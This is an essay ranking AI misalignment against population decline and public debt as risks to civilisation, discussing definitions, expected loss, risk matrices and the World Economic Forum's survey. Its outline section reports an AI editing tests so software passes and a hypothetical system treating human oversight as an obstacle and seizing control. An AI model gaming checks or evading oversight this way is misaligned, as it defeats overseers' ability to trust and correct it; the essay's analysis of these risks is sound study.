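# Ranking AI Misalignment Against Population Decline and Public Debt as Risks to Civilisation

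## What kinds of risk are AI misalignment, population decline and public debt?

Writers on the long-run future of civilisation sometimes list AI misalignment, population decline and public debt together as dangers. AI misalignment means that an artificial intelligence system pursues aims its makers and users did not intend. Population decline eventually follows when people have too few children to replace themselves. Public debt is the money that governments owe, and it becomes a danger when it keeps growing faster than the economy.

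Computer scientists and philosophers study AI misalignment, demographers study population decline, and economists study public debt. These professions are mostly separate, and each has its own idea of what a disaster is. A fair amount of the disagreement over how to rank the three risks comes from this difference and arises before anyone estimates a probability.

### Existential, global catastrophic and civilisational risk

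Existential risk is the strictest of the terms in use. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) reserves it for outcomes that would either annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The philosopher Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) sorts these outcomes into extinction, a collapse of civilisation with no recovery, and a dystopia with no way out. Ord defines an existential risk as one that threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential (quoted in Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity*). He adds that he does not mean to exclude the value of animals, or of whatever might succeed Homo sapiens.

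For Bostrom, a catastrophe is existential only if the damage is permanent. He counts a world war fought with conventional weapons, or a Nazi-style Reich lasting a decade, as horrible but endurable, since humanity could eventually recover. A repeat of the Second World War would therefore not qualify, despite its tens of millions of dead. A worldwide Reich that could never be removed would qualify even if most people survived it, or if it killed no one.

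Global catastrophic risk has no agreed threshold. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025), a review of research on what could kill everyone, gives two. Bostrom and Milan Ćirković proposed 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage. The Global Challenges Foundation uses the death of a tenth of the world's population, which would be about 820 million of the 8.2 billion people now alive, or roughly eighty times as many deaths. COVID-19 caused about 15 million excess deaths in its first two years, by the World Health Organization's estimate, which is above the first threshold but far below the second. The dollar figure matters for debt because a worldwide financial crisis could do 10 trillion dollars of damage while killing comparatively few people, and would then count as a global catastrophe only under the first definition.

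Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, also use the one-tenth threshold, and add that humanity can eventually recover from a global catastrophe, which distinguishes it from an existential one. Nuclear war could rank very differently on lists of the two kinds of risk. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites modelling in which more than 5 billion people could die after a war between Russia and the United States, mostly because smoke would block sunlight and crops would fail. Other modellers expect much less smoke. On the grimmer estimate, nuclear war would rank near the top of a list of global catastrophes. Yet ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks such a war is unlikely to cause extinction directly, so it belongs on a list of existential risks mainly because it would leave survivors less able to cope with later threats.

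Civilisational risk is an even looser term, covering any threat to the working of complex society, sudden or slow, with no agreed threshold. In *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, the legal scholars Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024) do not define the term, but they argue for studying what it covers. They say research on existential risk has concentrated on single spectacular events, although historical civilisations mostly fell through slow and tangled processes, which they call boring. Their examples of weaknesses that could contribute to such a collapse include recurring global economic meltdown, which offers the easiest way to include public debt in a list of such risks.

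Because the term is loose, what counts as a risk depends a good deal on what people happen to be worried about. Population has stayed on the list, for example, while the fear has shifted from growth to decline. Liu and colleagues count social norms that promote *high* fertility and unsustainable population growth as a cultural weakness. ÓhÉigeartaigh records half a century of concern that rising numbers would bring about civilisation's collapse, but also cites newer research suggesting that the world's population will peak and begin to fall within this century.

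### The three risks in outline

A misaligned AI system pursues something other than what people wanted from it, even if nobody meant any harm and the system is not broken. For example, a programmer might tell a system to make a piece of software pass its tests, and the system might edit the tests. Grey and Segerie call this specification gaming and report early examples in existing systems. Researchers worry about the same problem in a system far more capable than its makers. ÓhÉigeartaigh describes a system that treats human oversight as an obstacle to get round, and then alters the Earth's environment on a large scale because human survival is not among its aims.

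Misuse differs from misalignment because the AI system does what its user wants, as when someone gets it to help design a pathogen. Grey and Segerie add a category of systemic risk for harms such as mass unemployment or the concentration of power, which can arise without any single system behaving badly. They concede that most real cases will mix the categories. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* quotes Ord drawing similar distinctions. He finds an AI system seizing control the most plausible existential risk from AI, and separately lists a slow slide into a future run by AI and the deliberate misuse of very powerful systems. He also notes that builders may be trying to win wars or maximise profits, without considering whether their systems match human values. An entry for "AI" in a ranking may therefore cover more than misalignment, and it is worth checking how much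 of the entry misalignment accounts for.

Demographers measure the birth rate by the total fertility rate, the number of children a woman would have over her life at current rates. A population needs a rate of about 2.1 to replace itself, rather than exactly 2, because some children die young and slightly more boys than girls are born. Geruso and Spears (2026), in *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility*, put the world average at about 5 in 1950 and a little above 2 today, with two-thirds of people living in countries below replacement. In an abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026), the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick conclude that humanity as a whole is now probably below replacement for the first time.

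Qazinform's *Global fertility may have fallen below replacement level for the first time* reports that Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick put the world's fertility rate in 2026 at no more than 2.19, just below the worldwide replacement level of about 2.20. That level is higher than 2.1 because mortality and sex ratios vary between countries. The United Nations estimates the rate at 2.23. The two economists accept that measurement error could account for a difference this small, and care more about the direction of the trend. They have decent evidence that it is downward. *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* (Aris, 2026) reports that 37 countries recently recorded about 1.65 million fewer births than the United Nations had projected, a shortfall of 9.3 per cent.

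The world's population does not shrink as soon as fertility falls below replacement, because the large generations born decades ago are still having children and old people are living longer. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect the population to peak at about nine billion around 2056, while the United Nations expects a peak of about 10.3 billion in the 2080s. The decline would then compound. If women averaged 1.5 children instead of the 2.1 needed to replace the population, each generation would be nearly 30 per cent smaller than the one before, and the fourth smaller generation would be about a quarter of the size of the last one before the decline.

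Economists usually express public debt as a debt ratio, the government's debt divided by a year's national output. The ratio can stay level while the debt grows, as long as output grows at the same rate. For example, a government that owes a full year's output, in an economy growing at 4 per cent a year before adjusting for inflation, can borrow about 4 per cent of output every year without raising the ratio. If it borrows more than that year after year, the ratio climbs. A country can have a high ratio without a crisis, and Japan's has been above 200 per cent for years. A crisis comes if lenders lose confidence and demand interest that the government cannot afford. The government must then default, print money, or quickly cut spending and raise taxes.

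### An event, a trend and a recurring crisis

A catastrophe from misaligned AI would be an event, and it has not happened, so its probability cannot be estimated from past cases. Ord told Andy Fitch, in an interview about his book, that to pin down a chance of around one in a hundred, a scientist might want a thousand trials, with the outcome occurring in ten or so. No such trials exist for an existential catastrophe, and after a first catastrophe nobody would be in a position to apply the lesson. Researchers have to judge the risk from indirect evidence, which Ord admits scientists find less comfortable, and they can overreact as well as underreact.

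Population decline is a trend, and governments count births every year, but projections based on those counts have changed a lot. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* puts the chance that world population will peak within this century at 80 per cent, up from around 30 per cent a decade earlier. The consequences of the trend are also unfamiliar. *How Do Falling Birth Rates Affect Economic Growth*, from the American economic research organisation NBER, describes the coming decline as the first sustained one since the bubonic plague of the fourteenth century. But the plague reduced the population by killing people, and the survivors could then have large families. No one has observed a worldwide decline caused by people choosing to have fewer children.

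Public debt is both a trend, measured by the publicly available debt-to-GDP ratio, and a possible event, a debt crisis, of which there are many past examples. Philip II of Spain stopped payment to his creditors four times in the sixteenth century, Argentina defaulted in 2001, and Greece imposed losses on its bondholders in 2012. Economists can therefore compare many crises and work out how often they follow a given level of debt, how severe they are and how long they last. But they can learn little from these crises in single countries about one in which several of the largest economies fail together, with no solvent neighbour to help.

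| | AI misalignment | Population decline | Public debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Unknown: a sudden seizure of control, or a slide over decades | Decades to the peak, then generations of shrinking | The ratio climbs for years; a crisis can break within weeks |
| Precedent | Small failures in existing systems; none on a catastrophic scale | Some countries already shrinking; never a worldwide fall from low birth rates | Many national defaults over several centuries |
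| Reversibility | Small failures, yes; a permanent loss of human control, by definition no | Possible in principle; no rebound so far where lifetime births have fallen low | Usually, within years or decades and at a cost |
| Worst case | Extinction, or humanity permanently without power over its future | Extinction within a few centuries, if birth rates never stop falling | Worldwide financial collapse and political breakdown; no evident route to extinction on its own |

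On whether population decline can be reversed, Geruso and Spears distinguish the birth rate in a given year, which fluctuates as couples delay or bring forward having children, from the number of children each generation of women has had by the end of its childbearing years. Payments to parents can have large effects on the yearly rate but barely change the lifetime number. Where lifetime births have fallen low, they have not come back up, though this record covers only decades and the question concerns centuries. *Long-term population projections* (2024) finds that the size at which the world's population might eventually settle depends on when births start rising towards replacement, so a late recovery would still stop the decline, but at a much smaller population.

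The worst-case date comes from Swanson and Tayman (2025), in *Human Extinction*. They took the ratio of children under five to adults aged 15 to 44, which fell by 7.5 per cent between 2019 and 2024, and assumed that it would keep falling by 7.5 per cent every five years. On that assumption, the world would have 2.8 billion people in 2124, 360 million in 2174 and none in 2394. The ratio would be about a fifth of today's by 2124 and still falling. The calculation follows correctly from the assumption, but it is not evidence that the assumption will hold for nearly four centuries. Geruso and Spears make the more modest point that even a steady birth rate will keep a population shrinking indefinitely if it is anywhere below two children per two adults.

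### Hazards and risk factors

Liu and colleagues adapt a formula from disaster research to describe existential risk as hazard × vulnerability × exposure. A hazard is an outside source of danger, such as an earthquake. Vulnerability is a weakness in human systems, such as badly built houses, and exposure is the contact between the two, such as a city's position on a fault. A strong earthquake may kill thousands in such a city but would harm nobody under an empty desert. The terms have no units, so the formula cannot give a probability. It does show why reducing a weakness can be worth as much as removing a hazard, and sometimes more, since one weakness may leave a society open to several hazards.

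Ord calls a cause that works in this indirect way a risk factor. It may do little permanent harm itself, but it raises the chance of catastrophes that would. His main example is war between great powers. He told Fitch that ruling out such a war over the coming century would remove perhaps a tenth of all existential risk. The tenth is a guess, but it shows how large a risk factor can be. If the total risk were 10 per cent, a tenth of it would be one percentage point. That is more than a thousand times the chance of an asteroid more than a kilometre wide striking the Earth in the coming century, which ÓhÉigeartaigh, citing Ord, gives as 1 in 120,000.

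Most of this literature treats misaligned AI as a direct hazard, meaning that it could end or permanently cripple civilisation without any other disaster. The classification is not entirely settled, and Liu and colleagues place it among vulnerabilities that people maintain on purpose. Population decline can be classed as either a direct hazard or a risk factor. Swanson and Tayman treat it as a direct route to extinction. Spears and Geruso (2023), in *With a Whimper*, are more concerned that a small population would be highly vulnerable to a threat that a larger one could survive, which makes depopulation a risk factor. Public debt is a risk factor on almost any account, because a government that cannot borrow would struggle to respond to a war or a pandemic.

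A ranking that includes only direct hazards will therefore put debt at or near the bottom, however likely a debt crisis is. A ranking that also includes risk factors has to decide where to count the deaths they contribute to. If a debt crisis helps start a war, the ranking could count the deaths under debt, war, or both, but counting them twice would overstate the total.

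## How is a ranking of civilisational risks built?

People who rank risks have to make several choices, most of them before they estimate anything. They decide which risks to list, how broadly to define each one, and whether to count war deaths under debt or under war. They also decide what counts as a loss and over what period. They need a source for their probabilities and a rule for combining those with the losses. They can then rank the risks by size alone or by how much anybody could do about them. Two people who agree on all the facts could make these choices differently and publish opposite rankings.

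### What goes on the list

People who list civilisational risks usually start with those their own field already studies. For *The State of Global Catastrophic Risk Research*, Jehn, Engler and colleagues searched a database and found 3,437 documents that mentioned global catastrophic or existential risk. They sorted the relevant ones by shared references into ten groups, including AI, climate change, pandemics and food security. None was about birth rates or public debt. Someone drawing up a list from this literature would readily include AI but might never consider the other two. Those two risks may be missing because they are less dangerous, or only because demographers and economists publish elsewhere and use other terms.

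The breadth of an entry also affects its rank. An entry for "AI" will always rank at least as high as one for misalignment alone. If a list splits financial crisis into sovereign default, banking collapse and runaway inflation, each will rank lower than financial crisis would as a single entry.

Sometimes it is unclear which entry in a ranking a disaster belongs to. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, considers the common scenario in which AI makes it easy to design a virus that kills everyone. He argues that the hazard is the virus, and that people frightened by this scenario should worry at least as much about weak public health institutions. This seems right for misuse, where a person wants the virus and AI is one of several ways to get it. It works less well for a misaligned system that pursues control and would use any available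 weapon, since removing one weapon would leave the danger in place. Benthall treats that as a separate case, with AI itself as the hazard.

The engineers Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, advise choosing categories that do not overlap, so that no event appears twice. They also respond to a critic of an American study of nuclear reactor accidents, who had said that he worried less about the accidents on the list than about the ones nobody had thought of. They suggest adding a last category, "other", and giving it a probability like the rest. They point out that there is always one piece of evidence about this category, which is that nothing in it has happened yet. That is fairly reassuring for a type of reactor with a long record, but much less so for a technology that is a few years old.

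### What counts as a loss, and for how long

*Apocalypse Next* (Davies, 2024), a book from the free-market Institute of Economic Affairs in London, sets out several criteria for measuring losses, including extent and scale. Extent is the number of people and the area affected. Davies says it can go beyond everyone alive to include people not yet born, and even other species. Scale is how badly each person suffers, from inconvenience to the loss of everything they value. Davies calls wealth that would have existed without the disaster a virtual loss, and notes that insurers only sometimes include such losses.

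Where population decline ranks depends largely on whether the count includes people who are never born. They do not suffer, so a count restricted to people who exist will include only the effects of a shrinking society on its members. Including people who are never born will make the loss enormous. Which count is right is a question for population ethics.

A ranking also depends on the unit used to measure harm. A worldwide debt crisis looks large in dollars and small in deaths. Health researchers prefer years of healthy life, and a Lancet Commission has put AI on the same scale as obesity and ageing. But no unit suits every risk, and converting between units requires an exchange rate that somebody has to make up. 80,000 Hours, which gives careers advice to people who want to do good, is unusual in publishing its rates, in *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*.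 It treats a 1 per cent cut in the risk of extinction as worth the same as saving a billion years of healthy life every year, or raising the world's annual output by 100 trillion dollars. It calls these trade-offs extremely uncertain and says they depend heavily on the user's values. Kaplan and Garrick would allow an analyst to avoid converting by reporting deaths and money separately, but this would produce two rankings, which might differ.

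The time horizon of a ranking can run from the next election to the end of the species. The World Economic Forum, for instance, asks its survey respondents about the next two years and the next ten. Risks that are likely to happen soon rank higher over a short horizon. Lengthening the horizon raises the rank of risks that do lasting damage, because a permanent loss keeps adding to the total harm every year after a temporary one would have ended.

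### Where the probabilities come from

Analysts can count past debt crises and project population trends, but for misaligned AI they rely mostly on judgement. A ranking lists all three estimates in one column, which makes this difference in evidence hard to see.

Kaplan and Garrick think that judgements can be used as probabilities as long as everyone knows what the numbers mean. They use "frequency" for the result of repeated trials, real or imagined, and "probability" for a degree of belief. To give belief a scale, they imagine a basket of 1,000 numbered coupons. If you say that your horse has a 0.632 chance of winning tomorrow, you are as confident that it will win as you would be of drawing a coupon numbered 632 or lower. A forecaster who gives AI catastrophe a 2 per cent chance is as confident that it will happen as of drawing a coupon numbered 20 or lower.

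A forecaster's probability can be meaningful and still be badly wrong, and there are no repeated trials to expose the mistake. Kaplan and Garrick reply that probability is meant for situations where data are scarce, and that people who refuse to use it will still have to make decisions. That is a good argument for writing the number down, but it doesn't justify treating it like a default rate compiled from centuries of records. A careful ranking would give a range for each probability and check whether the order of the risks stays the same across those ranges.

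### Expected loss

The standard way to combine probabilities with losses is to multiply them. For each thing that could happen, take its probability p and the size of the loss L, multiply the two, and add up the results:

expected loss = (p₁ × L₁) + (p₂ × L₂) + … + (pₙ × Lₙ)

A 10 per cent chance of losing £1,000 has an expected loss of £100. Each person who takes the gamble loses either £1,000 or nothing, and £100 is the average over many people. Engineers usually state the probability per year and the damage in money, so the expected loss is in euros per year, as TU Delft's *Definition of Risk* explains.

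Kaplan and Garrick consider this misleading as a definition of risk. For them, a risk analysis answers three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences? The answers fill a table with one row for each scenario s, giving its probability p and its consequence x. The risk is the whole table:

R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

On this definition, risk is probability *and* consequence, rather than the usual probability *times* consequence. Multiplying gives a rare disaster and a common nuisance the same risk if their products are equal, and Kaplan and Garrick say that these are "clearly not the same thing at all". They prefer a curve showing, for each level of damage, the chance of suffering at least that much. Because analysts are also unsure of the probabilities, Kaplan and Garrick would ideally use a family of curves.

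The objection is sound, but curves are hard to rank. If one risk is more likely to do moderate damage and another is more likely to do extreme damage, their curves cross, and ranking them requires deciding how much worse the extreme damage is. A ranking needs one number for each risk, and expected loss is the most natural choice, provided the table behind it is also published.

### Three invented risks

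An invented example shows how much the ranking depends on the time horizon. The unit is one year of human welfare, meaning everything that makes life good for everyone alive that year. For simplicity, the example assumes that every year counts the same and that nothing else threatens humanity in the meantime.

- Risk A is a 2 per cent chance, spread evenly over 75 years, of losing everything for good.
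- Risk B is a certain loss that rises evenly to 10 per cent of welfare by year 75, stays there for 100 years and then ends.
- Risk C is a 50 per cent chance, spread evenly over 10 years, of losing 5 per cent of welfare for 10 years.

A is roughly like a catastrophe from misaligned AI, B like population decline and C like a debt crisis. The numbers are chosen to make the arithmetic easy and are not estimates.

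The first comparison uses a 75-year horizon. If A happens, it does so on average halfway through and wipes out the remaining 37.5 years, so its expected loss is 2 per cent of 37.5 years, or 0.75 years. B causes an average loss of 5 per cent over the 75 years, or 3.75 years. The expected loss from C is half of 5 per cent of ten years, or 0.25 years.

With a 10-year horizon, A shrinks to about 0.013, because only 10/75 of its 2 per cent falls inside the period and a catastrophe would wipe out five of the ten years on average. B has barely started. C halves, because on average half of the crisis falls after the horizon. Over 1,000 years, a catastrophe under A would destroy 962.5 years on average, B adds a century at 10 per cent to its earlier 3.75, and C is unchanged.

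| Horizon | A: small chance of total, permanent loss | B: certain, slow loss | C: likely, brief loss | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 0.013 | 0.067 | 0.125 | C |
| 75 years | 0.75 | 3.75 | 0.25 | B |
| 1,000 years | 19.25 | 13.75 | 0.25 | A |
| 1,000 years, if B never ends | 19.25 | 96.25 | 0.25 | B |

The top-ranked risk changes with the time horizon, even though the probabilities stay the same. C ranks first for horizons up to about 19 years, B for horizons from there to 725 years, and A for longer ones. Someone who ranks A first on these numbers must therefore care a good deal about people living more than seven centuries from now. Discounting later years, as economists usually do, would bring the long-run totals closer to the short-run ones.

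The last row depends on whether B, the slow loss, ever ends, which is a question of fact. If the loss is permanent, its total over 1,000 years rises sevenfold and B returns to the top of the ranking. For population decline, this depends on whether birth rates ever recover.

The probability of A matters just as much. If it were 1 per cent instead of 2, A's 1,000-year total would be about 9.6, and B would lead even if B ended on schedule. To lead at 75 years, A would need a probability above 10 per cent. Forecasters could easily disagree by more than that about an event with no precedent.

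A permanent version of B has the same expected loss, at every horizon, as a 10 per cent chance of losing everything, spread over the same 75 years. Most people would not regard these as equally bad. Under B, humanity keeps nine-tenths of its welfare and has centuries to find a remedy, whereas a 10 per cent chance of losing everything will probably result in no loss but allows no second attempt if it does. Davies describes this difference using the writer Nassim Taleb's distinction between loss and ruin, and Kaplan and Garrick wanted their curves to show it.

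The example also shows how much the treatment of risk factors can affect the ranking. Suppose that B, while it lasted, weakened society enough to raise the chance of A from 2 to 3 per cent. The extra percentage point would be worth about 9.6 over 1,000 years. A leads by 28.9 to 13.75 if the list-maker counts this amount under A, but B leads by 23.4 to 19.25 if the list-maker counts it under B, which caused it.

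### Risk matrices

Many organisations rank risks without calculating them. Paté-Cornell, a specialist in engineering risk, contrasts quantitative analysis with qualitative assessments that describe risks with adjectives, such as "small" or "bigger than" some other risk. The most common tool for assigning these adjectives is the risk matrix, a grid with probability on the vertical axis and severity on the horizontal. Each cell is coloured, usually green for low risk, yellow for medium and red for high. Companies, armies and health services use these matrices, which provide an attractive one-page summary.

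Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, proved that a risk matrix, a grid that sorts risks by probability and severity, can put risks in the wrong order. Suppose both scales run from 0 to 1 and are split at 0.5, giving a two-by-two grid. A risk with a probability of 0.45 and a severity of 0.45 goes into the low cell, and its expected loss (probability times severity) is about 0.2. A risk with a probability of 0.55 and a severity of 0.1 goes into a medium cell and so ranks higher, although its expected loss is only 0.055, just over a quarter as large.

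Moving the lines between cells cannot fix this, as Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009), a blog post that goes through the proof, explains. Risks with the same expected loss lie along a downward-sloping curve, because a higher severity needs a lower probability to give the same product. The edges of the cells are all horizontal or vertical, so they cannot follow the curve. It cuts across cells, and risks with the same expected loss end up in different ones.

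Cox then set three conditions for a sensible grid. Every red risk must be larger than every green one. A risk must not jump straight from green to red as its probability and severity both rise. Risks of equal size should share a colour, at least at the two extremes. Only one colouring of a three-by-three grid in three colours meets all these conditions. The left-hand column and the bottom row are green, the top right-hand cell is red, and the other three cells are yellow.

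On this grid, with evenly spaced bands and severity measured as the share of welfare lost, risks A, B and C are all green. A is in the bottom row because it is so unlikely, even though it would destroy everything, and B and C are in the left-hand column because they are so mild. Yet over 1,000 years, A's expected loss is 77 times C's. Cox calls this range compression. He calculates that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than a tenth of randomly chosen pairs of risks.

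The errors are worst when the more severe risks are less likely. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, explain Cox's example, in which probability equals a fixed number minus severity. If that number is 0.75, a risk with a severity of 0.1 has a probability of 0.65 and an expected loss of 0.065. The two-by-two grid rates it medium. The grid rates a risk with a severity and probability of 0.375 as low, though its expected loss is 0.14. Every medium risk in this example has a smaller expected loss than every low one, so tossing a coin would give a better ranking. Lists of civilisational risks tend to have this pattern, because disasters that could end civilisation are rarer than recessions.

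Vatanpour and colleagues tested whether a risk matrix misorders real risks when the more severe ones are rarer. They placed twelve infections that can spread through blood transfusions on a larger matrix, using Canadian figures that came mostly from donors. The scales were logarithmic, so each band covered values about ten times those of the one before. Severe infections were much rarer, with a correlation of −0.81, but the matrix still put the real infections in a reasonable order. Epstein-Barr virus, rated medium, had a calculated risk of 90, while the largest risk in the low category was 3. The matrix misordered risks only after the researchers added invented infections that fitted the same general pattern. The low category was still very crude, since its largest risk was about a thousand times its smallest. They concluded that matrices should inform decisions without driving them, which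 seems fair for hospital infections. Such crude categories are more worrying in a list that spans everything from a recession to extinction, where two risks of the same colour could differ a thousandfold.

### Why the largest risk need not get the next pound

A ranking by expected loss shows which risks have the greatest expected harm. It doesn't show where to spend money, though people often read it that way. Davies, who wants governments to take catastrophes more seriously, accepts that it can be reasonable to believe in a risk and still spend nothing on it. The money has other uses, and perhaps none of the available measures is worth its cost.

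Over the 75-year horizon, B's expected loss is 3.75 years of human welfare and A's is 0.75. Suppose an extra £1 billion would remove a thousandth of B's loss or a fiftieth of A's. It would then save 0.00375 years if spent on B and 0.015 if spent on A. The money would do four times as much good if spent on A, even though A's expected loss is only a fifth of B's.

A ranking can account for this by listing only the amenable loss, the part of an expected loss that action could prevent. If people could prevent half of A's expected loss but only a twentieth of B's, the amenable losses would be about 0.38 and 0.19, and A would rank above B. Even then, the top entry might not be the best use of the next pound, because preventing that loss might be prohibitively expensive.

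The importance, tractability and neglectedness test tries to estimate what the next pound would do. According to *ITN framework*, a reference page on the idea, Holden Karnofsky developed it around 2013 while looking for causes that donors should fund, and Owen Cotton-Barratt turned it into a formula in late 2014. 80,000 Hours uses the formula under slightly different names. It multiplies three quantities:

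- importance: the good done for each percentage of the problem solved
- tractability: the percentage of the problem solved for each percentage increase in resources
- neglectedness: the percentage increase in resources that one extra pound represents

The percentages cancel, leaving the good done per extra pound. Suppose that solving a problem completely would do 1,000 units of good, that a 1 per cent increase in spending would solve 0.1 per cent of it, and that the world now spends £100 million a year on it. An extra £1 million is a 1 per cent increase, so it does one unit of good. If the world were already spending £10 billion, the same £1 million would be an increase of only 0.01 per cent and would do a hundredth of a unit, even though the problem would be just as important and a 1 per cent increase would still solve the same share of it.

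Ageing shows why a ranking can't rest on importance alone. 80,000 Hours attributes almost two-thirds of the world's ill health to ageing, and only a handful of institutes study how to prevent its underlying causes, so it scores very highly on both importance and neglectedness. But many scientists believe it is extremely hard to do anything about, which may be why so few work on it.

The test has weaknesses, some of which 80,000 Hours points out itself. Narrow problems score better than broad ones, so malaria will beat global health, which includes it, and an advocate can improve a cause's score by redrawing its boundaries. Scores for how worthwhile problems are can differ by a factor of 10,000, and 80,000 Hours does not believe that real differences are so large. The essay *Against neglectedness* argues that the formula gives neglectedness too much weight. The formula fits poorly where early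 money achieves little and a field becomes useful only after it has trained enough people. It also breaks down for a problem on which nobody spends anything, since any proportional increase from zero is infinite. This seldom happens in 80,000 Hours' own scoring, which normally assumes that every problem receives at least a million dollars, because even obscure problems usually attract some group that it may not have heard of. A direct estimate of what an extra pound would achieve is better than the three-part version, but such estimates are hard to make for AI misalignment, fertility and debt.

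Even with perfect scores, a ranking would not be enough to decide which projects to fund. *What's Wrong with Hazard‐Ranking Systems?* (Cox, 2009) finds that the common practice of funding projects from the top of a list until the money runs out can fail to pick the best set when the projects' results are linked. For example, if the two highest-ranked projects depend on the same untested technology and would succeed or fail together, a cautious government might do better to fund the first and the third. A ranking cannot show this because it scores each project separately.

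### Hidden value judgements

Most of the choices so far involve values as well as facts. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) argue that the study of existential risk hides these values. They say a "techno-utopian approach" has shaped the field since Bostrom founded it. By this they mean holding three beliefs together: that humans should become something greater through technology, that a larger total of happy lives is always better, and that effects on the far future matter most. They think few people hold all three, and they object to such an unusual outlook influencing which dangers count.

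Their best example is Bostrom's later definition of existential risk, which treats a permanent failure to reach the highest possible level of technology as an existential catastrophe. That puts a nuclear war that kills everybody in the same class as a billion years of fair and sustainable life with little new technology, which most people would find bizarre. Ord's definition avoids the problem by leaving humanity's "potential" undefined, but Cremer and Kemp think this makes matters worse. Readers can argue with Bostrom's values because he states them, whereas an analyst using a vague word can bring in values unnoticed. The definitions also don't specify how much potential must be lost, or how likely the loss must be, for a risk to qualify.

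Cremer and Kemp also distrust the distinction between direct risks and risk factors. Making it requires a story about how a hazard would kill everyone, and they say such stories are easiest to tell about things nobody has yet observed. They argue that this helps AI to rank above climate change, about which far more is known. Their complaint about evidence has weakened since they posted a first version of the paper in December 2021, because researchers have had much more capable AI systems to examine. Their complaint about method still applies, since obscure causes are not a reason to rank a risk higher.

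Risks can also be ranked by expected loss, which is the probability of a catastrophe multiplied by the value it would destroy. Bostrom has argued that so many people could live in the future that even the tiniest cut in existential risk is worth more than saving a billion lives today. By this measure, a risk of any probability, however small, can outrank all others if the future at stake is large enough. Cremer and Kemp compare this to a thought experiment in which a stranger claims to be a wizard and promises you a vast amount of happiness in exchange for your wallet. You are almost certain that he is lying, but handing it over has the higher expected value. They suggest ignoring risks that fall below some threshold of plausibility.

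Defenders of the field can answer that the disputed probabilities for AI are not tiny. If the chance of catastrophe is a few per cent, the risk to billions of living people is enough to justify concern, without any appeal to an astronomically large future. Cremer and Kemp anticipate this reply and say, correctly, that it leaves the general problem unsolved. But a ranking of AI, population and debt can do without a general solution if it uses a time horizon, such as 75 years, that is short enough to keep the distant future from determining the result.

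Another reply is that people with very different values would reach similar priorities. A religious believer, a utilitarian and a conservative who values inherited institutions can all agree that human extinction would be terrible, and Cremer and Kemp themselves accept that most people agree on this. This reply works well for the worst outcomes of AI misalignment, but much less well for population decline. If people have fewer children and nobody dies early, the size of the loss depends heavily on whether people who are never born count, and the three may well disagree about that.

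Some critics also think the paper exaggerates the importance of definitions, because most disagreement about AI is over what future systems will do. That may be true of arguments about AI alone, but it is doubtful for rankings that compare AI with other risks, since three different risks ranked first in the invented example without any disagreement about the facts.

Cremer and Kemp propose studying how likely disasters are separately from how bad they would be, stating assumptions openly, and letting assemblies of ordinary citizens judge which risks are worth taking. They admit that the separation can never be complete. Counting only deaths before 2100 is also a value judgement, in favour of people alive now, even though the result looks more scientific than Bostrom's. 80,000 Hours similarly argues for putting numbers on everything because explicit assumptions are easier for other people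 to challenge. It states that its own measure of scale gives priority to future generations, and invites readers who disagree to substitute another. A citizens' assembly could choose the measure with more authority than a careers organisation, but it would still have to decide how much weight to give to people not yet born, who cannot take part.

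## Where do published rankings place AI, debt and population?

Published lists of the gravest global risks usually include AI, sometimes include debt and rarely include falling birth rates. AI's rank varies widely. Ord puts it first among existential risks over the next century, whereas a large panel of business leaders, academics and officials put it 30th out of 33 global risks over the next two years. Much of that gap arises because Ord and the panel assessed different kinds of risk over different periods.

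### The World Economic Forum's survey

The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* contains the panel's answers. The Forum, which hosts the annual Davos meeting of business and political leaders, ran the survey in August and September 2025. It received 1,564 responses and kept 1,302 after discarding duplicates and any completed in less than two minutes. Of those 1,302 respondents, 1,105 rated the severity of at least one risk.

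The Forum gives respondents a fixed list of 33 risks. They score each from 1 to 7 for its "likely impact" on populations, the economy or environmental resources worldwide, once for the next two years and once for the next ten. The Forum averages these scores. For the current-year ranking, it instead asks which single risk is most likely to cause a global crisis in 2026 and counts the votes.

| Entry | 2026 (votes) | Next two years | Next ten years |
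|---|---|---|---|
| Adverse outcomes of AI technologies | 8th | 30th | 5th |
| Debt | 17th | 16th | 17th |
| Talent and/or labour shortages | Last | 29th | 32nd |

Confrontation between countries through tariffs, sanctions and similar measures ranks first for 2026 and for the next two years, and extreme weather ranks first for the next ten. AI rises 25 places between the two-year and ten-year lists, more than any other risk. The World Economic Forum suggests that AI ranks low on the two-year list because respondents may think its harms are still fairly distant, or may be counting them under other entries, such as armed conflict or misinformation. Misinformation ranks second on the two-year list, so that entry could include much of the worry about AI.

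AI came 8th for 2026 but 30th for a two-year period that includes 2026. The first ranking counts votes for the likeliest crisis of the year, while the second averages respondents' scores. Only 4 per cent of respondents, about fifty people, voted for AI, but that was enough for 8th place because most of the other risks got even fewer votes. A risk that a small group fears intensely can rank high in a vote but low in an average, which also includes the low scores other respondents gave it.

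The AI entry covers any harm from advances in AI, intended or not, to people, businesses, ecosystems or economies. In its chapter on AI, the World Economic Forum writes mainly about unemployment, loss of purpose and military mistakes. It calls a loss of control to AI systems "the ultimate threat to societies" but covers it in two paragraphs. The fifth-place ranking therefore applies to all these harms together, and the survey doesn't show where misalignment alone would have ranked.

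The debt entry is also broad, covering household and company debt as well as government debt. Its rank is nearly the same across time horizons, although it has risen three places on the ten-year list since the previous year's survey.

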